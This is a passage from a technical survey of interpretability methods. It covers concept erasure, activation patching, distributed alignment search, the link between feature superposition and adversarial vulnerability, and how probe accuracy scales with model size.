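If a component switches on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then rise as the dose increases. Instead, 68 of the 81 testable components had a slope reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at other doses fairly well. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, so they opposed the main neurons. On the names task in GPT-2, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the line, and all seven opposed the main heads. This is fairly good evidence that these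 components don't switch on only after a failure, but it covers two narrow tasks. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect on true-or-false verdicts, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text.

If there is a true backup, a test for a fixed concept can show a small effect even though the model still uses the concept. The small effect is the neuron's correct net effect if a counterweight offsets its large direct contribution.

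### Projecting out a probe's direction

When a concept lies along a direction instead of in particular neurons, an investigator can remove the component of the activation along a probe's weights $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

Removing the probe's direction $w$ from the model's activations makes the probe give the same reading for every input. If this also changes the model's behaviour in a way specific to the concept, and removing random directions doesn't have the same effect, the model depends on something along $w$.

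That something may include other features. Suppose two features have unit directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ with a cosine of 0.3, and the second is active at strength 1. Removing the first direction leaves $w_2 - 0.3\,w_1$. Reading this along $w_2$ gives

$$w_2 \cdot (w_2 - 0.3\,w_1) = 1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91.$$

So the second feature loses 9% of its reading, even on texts where the first feature is absent. The loss is the square of the cosine between the two features' directions. It is negligible for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which typically have a cosine of 0.016, but it is 49% when the cosine is 0.7. Related concepts are the most likely to have similar directions, and they are also the ones an investigator most needs to tell apart.

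Projecting out a probe's direction can also fail to remove the concept. In the earlier two-neuron example, the activations were $(f + n,\, n)$, with $f$ for French and $n$ for an unrelated quantity, and the best probe had weights (1, −1). Projecting out (1, −1) leaves $(f/2 + n,\ f/2 + n)$. If $n$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, a new probe trained on these projected activations is still right 84% of the time.

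### Linear concept erasure

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, deals with the remainder by repeating the procedure. It trains a probe, projects out its direction, trains another on what is left, and stops when new probes do no better than chance. In the two-neuron example, the second round removes (1, 1) and leaves nothing, so $n$ is lost too. Removing many directions also damages other features in larger layers. For example, removing 400 random directions from a layer of 4,096 dimensions reduces every other feature's squared length by about 10% on average.

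LEACE, from Belrose and colleagues (2023), avoids much of the damage by reading the concept along one direction and subtracting it along another. For a yes-or-no concept, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two class averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations. Then

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\, \delta.$$

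In Haufe and colleagues' terms, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is the filter and $\delta$ is the pattern. When French and English are equally common, LEACE turns $(f + n,\, n)$ into $(n + 0.5,\, n)$, which removes all information about French and leaves $n$ unchanged.

This edit makes the two class averages equal, which prevents linear probes from recovering the concept. At $w = 0$, the gradient of a logistic probe's training loss is proportional to the difference between the class averages. The loss is convex, so when that difference is zero, $w = 0$ minimizes it and the best logistic probe ignores the activations.

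Amnesic probing (Elazar et al., 2021) tests whether a model uses a property by erasing it. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase a property from the activations of the language model BERT, let the model continue, and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. How well a probe could read a property did not predict how much erasing it hurt word prediction, which is direct evidence that detecting a property doesn't establish that the model uses it.

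A drop beyond the random control suggests that the model uses the concept or something that shares its directions. A result with no drop is harder to interpret, because linear erasure can leave nonlinear information. Suppose an activation is always 0 for English texts, and is −1 or 1 equally often for French texts. Both averages are 0, so a logistic probe learns nothing, but two ReLU neurons in the next layer can compute the absolute value and separate the languages perfectly. Later layers may also recover the concept from token positions that the investigator did not edit.

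### Patching

Patching replaces an activation with the model's own activation on another input, called the donor. If the columns of $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions of interest, and $\tilde h$ is the donor's activation, patching only those directions gives

$$h' = h + P P^\top (\tilde h - h).$$

Patching allows a more specific prediction than deletion. If replacing "Monday" with "Thursday" makes the model give the right answer for Thursday, this is stronger evidence that the model uses the concept than if deletion makes it worse at dates.

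Patching from a donor can also limit the damage from overlap. If the donor differs only in the first of two features with a cosine of 0.3, patching along $w_1$ replaces that feature exactly and leaves the second unchanged. If the second feature differs too, the patch adds 0.3 times that difference along $w_1$. Pairs of texts that differ in a single fact therefore work much better than random pairs. Redundancy remains a problem, since patching one copy of a concept leaves the other copies with the old value.

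### The circle of weekdays

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used patching to test whether models use their circular representations of days and months. They first found circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping SAE latents with similar directions, then asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

| Model | Correct on weekdays | Correct on months |
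|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would give about 7 correct answers on weekdays and 12 on months. GPT-2 therefore has the circles but can't do the task, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues took the activation at the day's token and kept its five most variable directions, the rows of a matrix $V$. They trained a linear probe $Q$ to map these five numbers to a point on a circle, with day $\alpha$ at

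$$c(\alpha) = \big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big).$$

To change the day to $\alpha'$, they moved the activation to the new point on the circle and set everything else to its average $\bar h$:

$$h' = \bar h + V^\top Q^{+}\big(c(\alpha') - Q V \bar h\big),$$

where $Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which converts a point on the circle back into five numbers. Setting the rest to its average prevents other copies of the day from contradicting the new value.

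In early layers, the intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. It usually worked better than copying all five directions from a donor while leaving the rest unchanged. Tests with points inside and outside the circle showed that Mistral determines the day mainly from the angle. The result is strong evidence that two dimensions are enough to determine which day these models use. But it doesn't show that the models ordinarily use only those two, because the intervention removed the alternatives.

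The circle found by grouping SAE latents was more robust than the trained probe to a change of layer. The score is the logit of the original answer minus that of the new one, so a negative score means the intervention worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, the probe trained on that layer scored −2.58 and the SAE circle −2.01. When Engels and colleagues applied both in layer 6, the probe scored 0.03 and the SAE circle −2.32.

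A circle also makes it hard to delete a single day, because each day's direction lies in a plane that the model uses for the whole week. If the days are evenly spaced, projecting out the direction for Tuesday reduces Monday's reading along its own direction from 1 to 0.61. The readings for Friday and Saturday, which are almost opposite Tuesday, fall to 0.19.

### Distributed alignment search

An investigator often doesn't know which directions to patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS), developed by Geiger and colleagues, learns them by gradient descent. It starts with a proposed algorithm that has a named intermediate variable, such as the starting month. It then looks for a matrix $R$, with $k$ perpendicular unit columns, such that the swap

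$$h' = h + R\,(R^\top \tilde h - R^\top h)$$

changes the model's answer in the same way as changing the variable changes the algorithm's answer. The model stays frozen, and training adjusts $R$ to make the algorithm's answer more probable.

For example, the original question might be "two months after April" and the donor "six months after October". If $R$ captures only the starting month, the model should answer "December", two months after October. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on held-out pairs that give the predicted answer. High accuracy shows that the subspace can carry the variable's effect on the output, while low accuracy may mean only that $k$ is too small or that the variable isn't stored linearly.

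*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used DAS to revise the natural interpretation of the circle experiments, which is that models add by rotating around the circle. In Llama-3.1-8B, DAS could swap the starting month or the number of months with more than 95% accuracy at the last token of the question, just before the MLP in layer 18. After that MLP, accuracy for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the answer could be swapped instead. But no reliable circle for the answer appeared at that token until layers 22–25.

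Feucht and colleagues suspected that the model answered questions about months using ordinary addition, so they patched activations between the two tasks. Inserting the activation for "6 + 8 =" into a months question made the model answer "February", the 14th month counting from January. Inserting the activation for "six months after August" into an addition prompt made it answer 14. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. When the model answered a months question wrongly, patching still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time, so the error often came from converting the sum back to a month.

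These results are compatible with the circle experiments. The circle supplies the day or month for the calculation, but Llama adds the numbers in base 10 and then forms a circle again. A successful intervention at one token and layer therefore shows that the model uses the representation there, but doesn't show which algorithm the model applies to it.

DAS can also return a subspace that matches no single concept. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025) asked four models questions such as whether corgis are "daxable" if dogs are. A model could answer from the fact that corgis are dogs or from how similar corgis and dogs seem. Rodriguez and colleagues trained and tested DAS on subsets of the data that separated these explanations, and found that the subspaces reflected both. The models' answers depend on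 these subspaces, but the label "membership in a category" would describe only part of the information in them.

### Four tests on the same arithmetic

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, use the same activations to test separately whether a concept can be read out, what shape its representation has, whether it can be removed, and whether the model uses it. They gave GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B addition and multiplication problems with operands from 0 to 99, and analysed only the problems each model answered correctly. The concepts included digits, carries and partial products. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had reported that these models represent numbers on a helix, which affects their answers.

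For reading, Kumar and colleagues check whether the average activation varies with the concept's value more than it would with shuffled labels. For shape, they fit circles, helices and other curves inside the probe's subspace and compare them with a cubic polynomial. The removal step projects out the subspaces of related concepts, listed in advance. If the evidence gap between the shape and the polynomial is $g$ before the removal and $g^\perp$ afterwards, they compute

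$$\Delta = g - g^\perp,$$

and call the shape "owned" by the concept when $\Delta < 0$, and "inherited" from the related concepts otherwise. To test use, they replace the shape's directions with their average and compare the correct answer's logit with the result of doing the same to random subspaces of equal size.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| A linear method can read the concept | 89% of 1,620 cases |
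| The activations form a named shape | All 338 strongly supported comparisons chose a ribbon (a helix with a changing radius) or a torus |
| The shape belongs to the concept | 19% of 1,330 cases |
| The output depends on the shape | 41% of owned shapes and 42% of inherited ones |

Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests. Each case is one combination of model, task, layer, concept and way of preparing the activations, so the cases are not independent experiments. Removing the shape's directions (at most five) lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.6 for removing the probe's whole subspace.

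The low count is partly due to how the removal test works. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final digit comes from 3 × 7 = 21. The average activation for each final digit is therefore a mixture of the averages for the partial products that end in that digit. Removing the partial product's subspace also removes the final digit's, so we would expect the test to label the final digit "inherited" whether or not the model also uses it. Ablating the shape for the final digit lowered the correct answer's logit more than ablating random subspaces did in all three models. The useful findings are that ownership doesn't predict use and that reading is far more common than either.

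### Patching a dormant pathway

Kumar and colleagues note that their random subspaces can't rule out false positives in which patching a subspace produces the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed that this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024).

A small example along the lines of theirs has three neurons. The first and third equal $f$, which is 1 for French and 0 for English, while the second is always 0. The model's output is

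$$y = 2h_2 + h_3,$$

so it gets the language from the third neuron and ignores the first. Now patch the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a French donor into an English text. The donor's activation is (1, 0, 1) and the original is (0, 0, 0). The patch gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output becomes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, exactly as if the text were French.

The patch worked perfectly without changing the neuron the model uses. Instead, the difference in the first neuron, which has no effect on the output, changed the second, which affects the output but never varies on ordinary text. DAS could choose this direction as easily as the third neuron because both give perfect swaps. Ablation doesn't expose the mistake either, because projecting the same direction out of a French activation gives (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output falls from 1 to 0. A random direction would rarely combine the two neurons in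 this way, so a random control makes the result look more convincing.

Makelov and colleagues also produced the effect in language models, on the names task and on factual recall, and argued that it should be common. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-authored both papers.

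The example shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it spoils real results. Investigators can check for it by examining the components of a successful direction. In the example, patching either of the first two neurons alone does nothing, while patching the third alone changes the answer. Another warning sign is the value of 0.5 in a neuron that is otherwise always 0. In a distributed representation, though, the parts of a genuine direction may also do little on their own, so neither check is decisive.

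### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS allows only linear changes of coordinates. A concept stored nonlinearly might require a more flexible map $\phi$, which converts the activation into new coordinates, swaps some of them with the donor's, and converts the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h),\, \phi(\tilde h))\big).$$

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map $\phi$ can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that different inputs always give different activations and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output. A sufficiently complex map can then, in effect, identify the two inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce an activation that makes the network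 give that answer, so the investigator credits the network with computation that the map performs.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on the names task using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm first decides which of two orders the names appear in, then chooses a name. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

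Linear alignment search still has some value despite this result. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only after the model had been trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's. But Sutter and colleagues point out that linear maps sometimes did better than the model, and that preferring them assumes the linear representation hypothesis instead of testing it. An investigator can at least run the same search on a network with random weights and report the difference.

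Sutter and colleagues also describe their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting. Their nonlinear map did badly when the test data used different names from the training data. This suggests testing alignments on changes that a memorised map couldn't handle. Feucht and colleagues' swaps between addition and months are a good example, because the researchers had trained the subspaces on each task separately.

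## Adversarial training and the sharing of dimensions

Overlap between features makes interventions less precise and may also make networks easier to fool. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong. For instance, a change too small for people to notice can make an image classifier label a photo of a truck as a car. In adversarial training, developers generate such inputs during training and penalise the network's errors on them. If attacks depend on overlap, adversarial training might reduce the overlap, which might make a fixed concept easier to locate.

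### How small changes add up

If an attacker changes the strength of each feature $j$ in the toy autoencoder by $\delta_j$, the reading for feature $i$, before the offset and the ReLU, changes by

$$\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)\,\delta_j.$$

If features don't overlap, an attacker can shift the reading of feature $i$ only by changing feature $i$ itself. Overlap lets the attacker change every feature slightly and choose the signs so that all the contributions push the reading the same way. This rarely happens with ordinary inputs, because few features are active and their contributions partly cancel.

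Suppose the squares of the changes add up to at most $\eta^2$ and all the directions have length 1. The largest possible effect on the reading is then

$$\eta \sqrt{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2} = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{D_i}},$$

where $D_i$ is the feature's share of a dimension. An attack of a given size can therefore move the reading of a feature with a quarter of a dimension twice as far as that of a feature with a whole one.

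The effect is much larger in a crowded layer. If a million features are spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, each has a share of 0.004, and the attack is about 16 times as effective as it would be without overlap. Changing each feature by about 0.0001 ($\eta = 0.1$) could move the reading for French by 1.6, which is more than the usual difference between French texts and others. A probe is a readout too, so the same changes would make a probe for French misclassify texts. This worst case assumes that the attacker can change every feature independently, which real inputs may not allow.

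Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in their toy networks with attacks a tenth as large as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. This may be because, by the formula, the squared error from the best attack on one reading is $\eta^2/D_i$, which is proportional to the number of features per dimension when all features have equal shares. They calculated the attacks from the weights because searching for them by gradient descent was difficult. With very sparse features, the ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time, so the gradient was usually uninformative. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

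### Attacks that follow the overlap

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) run a more detailed test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their network receives several numbers as evidence for each class and has to name the class with the largest total. It compresses the input $x$ to $h = Ex$, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score $w_c \cdot h$ for each class $c$. Because the correct answer depends only on these totals, they can recompute it after an attack. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

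To make the network answer $t$ instead of $s$, an attacker has to raise the score of $t$ relative to that of $s$. An input change $\delta$ alters this margin by

$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot E\delta = \delta \cdot E^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

For a given length of $\delta$, the dot product is largest when $\delta$ points along $E^\top(w_t - w_s)$. In the trained networks, the evidence for each class enters $h$ along roughly the direction the network uses to read that class. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for class $c$ in proportion to $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$, even if $c$ is neither the source nor the target.

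A network might represent three classes in a plane, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). If the evidence for them is 0.8, 1 and 0, the activation is (0.8, 1) and the network correctly predicts the second class. An attacker who raises the evidence for the third class to 0.2 moves the activation to (0.94, 0.86), and the network then predicts the first class, even though the evidence for the first two classes hasn't changed and the second still has the most. If the third direction were (0.71, 0.71), it would overlap equally with the other two, and changing its evidence wouldn't change the margin between them. Both arrangements fit three classes into two dimensions, so what an attack can do depends on how the directions are arranged as well as on how crowded they are.

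Attacks found by gradient search closely matched the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues also kept one class perpendicular to the rest during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

When every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In that case each score depends only on the evidence for its own class, so an attacker can change the answer only by changing which class really has the most evidence. With more classes per dimension, accuracy under attack fell:

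| Width of the layer | One class per dimension | Two per dimension | Three per dimension | Four per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes also increases from left to right in each row, which could make the task more fragile for other reasons. But ten classes in five dimensions held up far better (87.2%) than eight classes in two (11.1%), so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation.

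The same account predicts when an attack on one network will also fool another. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of the other's, the dot products are the same, and so are the best attacks. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When Stevinson and colleagues correlated the inputs strongly enough to force nearly the same arrangement every time, 98% of attacks transferred.

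### From toy networks to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on standard sets of small images, with a narrow layer inserted just before the output. For each successful attack, they compared how much it pushed the image towards each class with how much that class's direction overlapped with $w_t - w_s$. They left out the source and target classes, for which the two measures would agree automatically. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

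Part of this trend would appear anyway, because in two dimensions there are few ways to move an activation from one class to another. If the class directions were evenly spread and an attack moved the activation in a random direction that merely favoured the target over the source, the average correlation would be about 0.64. The measured 0.89 is well above that, but comparing it with zero overstates the effect.

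Adding dimensions did not make these classifiers robust. Going from two dimensions to ten lowered the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised ordinary accuracy from 58% to 89%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues use this result to argue that attacks don't succeed merely because a narrow network is worse at everything. The result is also fairly strong evidence that overlap between the classes is not the main weakness of the wider networks. Stevinson and colleagues measured overlap only at the output, so features in earlier layers might still overlap. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not necessary.

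A network can also become crowded without a narrow layer. In a classifier with 384 dimensions, increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation between attacks and overlap from 0.14 to 0.79. A wide layer may therefore have much less usable room than its width suggests, so comparing the number of features with the number of units may underestimate crowding.

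### Does adversarial training reduce sharing?

If overlap helps attackers, a network trained to resist attacks should have less of it. Elhage and colleagues tested this briefly in their toy networks. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as large as the input.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, took the idea further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy autoencoders with 100 features and 20 dimensions, using equal weights for errors on ordinary and attacked inputs. Their measure of superposition is the number of features per dimension,

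$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \|w_i\|^2,$$

which works because a feature that the network has learned usually has a direction of length about 1, and one that it ignores has a length near 0. At the same sparsity, adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In a pair that they examined closely, the average overlap was about half as large in the robust network.

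The amount of superposition did not fully predict robustness. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others, as in the example with three classes.

Nobody can list the true features of a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on the activations of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. They used versions that other researchers had trained against attacks of different sizes. With the same number of latents active, the SAEs had lower reconstruction error on the more robust versions. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because an SAE has to leave out or confuse more features when more of them share a layer's dimensions.

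They say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error, but adversarial training might make the activations vary mainly along a few directions. An SAE would then reconstruct them more accurately even if no features had overlapped in either network. Shi and colleagues also note that nobody has tested for confounds of this kind.

In a second experiment, ordinary images activated an average of 126 latents in the last stage of ResNet18, while images altered by a strong multi-step attack activated 351. One would expect such an increase if attacks work by switching on many overlapping features. However, a weaker one-step attack raised the average there only to 128, and an SAE trained on ordinary images may respond erratically to unusual ones.

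### Which features a robust network drops

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed an older explanation of adversarial examples that doesn't involve overlap. They suggested that some patterns in images, which they called non-robust features, predict the class but can be reversed by a small change. In one experiment, networks trained on attacked images labelled with the attacker's target class still classified ordinary images correctly. The attacks must therefore have contained patterns typical of the target class. Gorton and Lewis reply that such patterns could be mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another, so the two explanations may be compatible.

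*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to share the dimensions. Elimadi tested this on Gorton and Lewis's toy network, scaling 30 features by 6 to make them strong and 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. At the two highest levels, the ordinarily trained networks dropped none.

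The experiment's design nearly guarantees this clear result. The attacks were a tenth as large as the average input, or about 0.9 at the highest sparsity tested, while the weak features never exceeded 0.2. An attacker could therefore erase or fake any weak feature, so representing it would have helped the network little. The strong features were at least 5.4 when active, too large for an attack of 0.9 to erase. Real features presumably vary more gradually in strength, and the experiment doesn't show where the cut-off would be.

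Elimadi also compared the two kinds of training on features of equal strength. The robust networks again dropped more features, but Elimadi chose the range of sparsity because the effect appears there. Both kinds of network dropped most features when features were active at least 30% of the time, and kept all of them when features were active at most 2% of the time. If many of a language model's features are that rare, the toy result gives no reason to expect adversarial training to remove them.

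### When the feature count rises

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features, according to Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They train an SAE on a layer, add up each latent's activation over many inputs, and divide by the total for all latents. If $p_i$ is the resulting share of latent $i$, the effective number of features is

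$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four latents with equal shares of the activation count as four features. If one latent has 70% of the activation and three others have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values that Bereska and colleagues calculated from the networks' weights.

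The experiments used networks of various sizes, trained on small images with attacks of increasing strength. When a network had to distinguish only two classes, adversarial training often raised the effective number of features, by up to a factor of two. With ten classes, the number often fell, by as much as 60%. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. Among networks with a single hidden layer, those with 8 neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes.

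Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network with spare capacity add features that help it resist attacks, while a network without spare capacity must lose some features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of features fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in late ones. In a network a quarter as wide, the number no longer rose in late layers.

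The explanation doesn't account for every result. On some three-class tasks, weak attacks during training raised the number of features and stronger ones lowered it below where it started. Some two-class networks also had fewer features than three-class networks, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Most of these networks were small, and each condition had only three random starts, so the general pattern is more convincing than any single result.

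### Why the measures disagree

Gorton and Lewis report less superposition in robust versions of ResNet18, while Bereska and colleagues report more effective features in the late layers of their robust versions. The two groups used different images, attacks and SAEs, but their results could disagree even on the same network because their measures respond to different changes.

| Measure | Where researchers can use it | How it can change without a change in overlap |
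|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension (Gorton and Lewis, Elimadi) | Toy networks with known features | Falls if all the directions get shorter |
| SAE reconstruction error (Gorton and Lewis) | Any layer | Falls if activations vary along fewer directions |
| Effective features per neuron (Bereska and colleagues) | Any layer | Rises if the network uses its features more evenly |
| Overlap between class directions (Stevinson and colleagues) | The output of a classifier | Says nothing about overlap in earlier layers |

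For example, suppose a network has two perpendicular features, one with 90% of the total activation and the other with 10%. An SAE that recovers both gives $F \approx 1.4$. If adversarial training evens out the shares, $F$ rises to 2, although the network still has the same two perpendicular features. If the training also removes some noise from the layer, the SAE's reconstruction error falls. The rise in $F$ would then suggest more superposition and the fall in error less, although the network had none before or after training.

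The last two rows that use SAEs are also subject to the faults of SAEs. If the dictionary splits one concept into several latents, $F$ goes up without any change in the network. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical SAE settings instead of treating $F$ as a literal count. That comparison can still mislead if SAEs split concepts more on robust networks, and nobody has ruled this out.

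The toy experiments remain good evidence that overlap can cause vulnerability and that adversarial training can reduce overlap. For larger networks, the evidence is too indirect to show whether adversarial training usually increases or reduces overlap.

### What this means for locating a concept

If adversarial training makes a layer less crowded, a probe for a concept that remains would pick up less interference, but dropping features is a very inefficient way to reduce it. For random directions, the typical interference depends on how many features are active, not on how many the layer stores. The million features in 4,096 dimensions have a typical overlap of 0.016. By the averaging argument behind the Welch bound, this overlap can halve only if at most about 5,500 features remain. The network would have to drop more than 99% of its features, probably including the concept the investigator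 is probing for.

Rearranging the features could help more. If features that often occur together became perpendicular, interference on ordinary texts would fall even if the network dropped no features. There is little sign of this so far, since Gorton and Lewis found that robust toy networks arranged their features very similarly to ordinary ones, but with less superposition.

Less overlap between features also doesn't place a concept in fewer neurons, since perpendicular features can still share neurons. Bereska and colleagues found a possible example in small networks trained with dropout to determine whether the number of ones in a set of bits was odd or even. Dropout cut the effective number of features by up to half. They suggest that each feature has to occupy several neurons to survive when dropout switches some off, which leaves room for fewer features. If so, a network can have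 less superposition and more redundancy, and an investigator would learn even less from deleting one neuron.

Some evidence from image models points the other way. Engstrom and colleagues (2019) found that the neurons of adversarially trained classifiers correspond more closely to things people recognise, which Gorton and Lewis attribute to reduced superposition. Bereska and colleagues point out that this can't be the full explanation if robust networks sometimes gain features, and suggest that richer features may instead replace shortcuts that people couldn't interpret. Under either explanation, a neuron that is easy to describe may be only one of many that carry a concept.

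Adversarial training may also remove a concept. In Elimadi's networks, the dropped features have directions of almost zero length, so no probe could read them from the hidden layer. An investigator who found nothing in a robust network would need to know whether the concept was present before adversarial training. Even if the training made a concept easier to locate, the same concept might still be spread over hundreds of neurons in the original network, whose weights are different.

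All of this evidence comes from toy networks and image classifiers. None of these studies trained the same probes on an ordinary language model and an adversarially trained copy of it. The image results may not carry over to language models, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. Adversarial training for language models has to alter the token vectors or search for different wording, and either method could affect the features differently than changing pixels does.

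A direct comparison would train an ordinary probe and sparse probes with various numbers of units $q$ on the same labelled texts and layers in both models. If the ordinary probe did equally well on both models but the sparse probe with $q = 1$ was much more accurate on the robust model, the concept would be more concentrated there, although other copies might remain. If the ordinary probe did worse on the robust model, the concept might have weakened or disappeared, or the model might store it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

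## Comparisons across model sizes

Several groups have trained the same probes on small and large language models. Their comparisons cover how accurately a probe reads a concept, how many units the probe needs to do so, how many units the model needs to work normally, and how much removing a unit changes the output.

Probe accuracy, the number of neurons a probe needs, and the effect of removing one neuron can change independently. Suppose a small model has one neuron that is active only on French text, while a large model has 40 such neurons, each contributing a fortieth as much to the output. A probe is equally accurate on both models and needs only one neuron in either. But removing one of these neurons removes the small model's whole French signal and only 2.5% of the large model's.

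### Probe accuracy by size

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to read places and times from Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the probes did better on the larger models. Marks and Tegmark probed several sizes of one model family for truth in the same year. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) compared 20 models from five families on six tasks. Its texts come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, a true statement puts Bruce Darnell in the United States Army, and its false partner puts him in the Marine Corps.

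Their main probe reads every layer at every token, and they measure its error as one minus the AUC. On the truth task with a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 on the largest (72 billion). A power law fits the seven sizes well:

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of $N$ therefore lowers the error by about 14%. In the other families a doubling lowered it by between 7% and 24%, and the fitted error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and family.

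Two models are not enough to see this trend reliably. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to neighbouring pairs of Qwen2.5 models, one of the six pairs had a higher error for the larger model. The slope became stable only when the largest model in the fit was about ten times the size of the smallest.

The size of the gap also depends on the number of labels. With $n$ labels, their formula for the error is

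$$E(N, n) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{3{,}400}{3{,}400 + n\sqrt{N}}.$$

The probe's error starts at 0.5 (chance) and falls towards $E(N)$ as labels are added. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.44 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.18 for the largest. This gap of 0.26 is more than twice the gap with a million labels, so a study with few labels can make a concept look almost absent from a small model when it is only harder for the probe to learn.

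Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, found a similar trend with a simpler probe, the difference between average activations on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They fitted it on examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on 67 datasets that each target one kind of grammatical error. They counted the probe as successful on a dataset if it clearly beat copies fitted to shuffled labels in the same model, by at least five percentage points. It succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets in Pythia-14M, the smallest of their 25 models, and on 63 in Qwen3-14B, the largest.

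However, Li and Kim read only the final layer, which may exaggerate the advantage of large models. On the truth task, Wu and Wei found that reading the final layer instead of the best one raised the error by 0.084 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model but by only 0.018 in the largest. If the same is true for grammar, part of the trend arises because small models' final layers are less readable.

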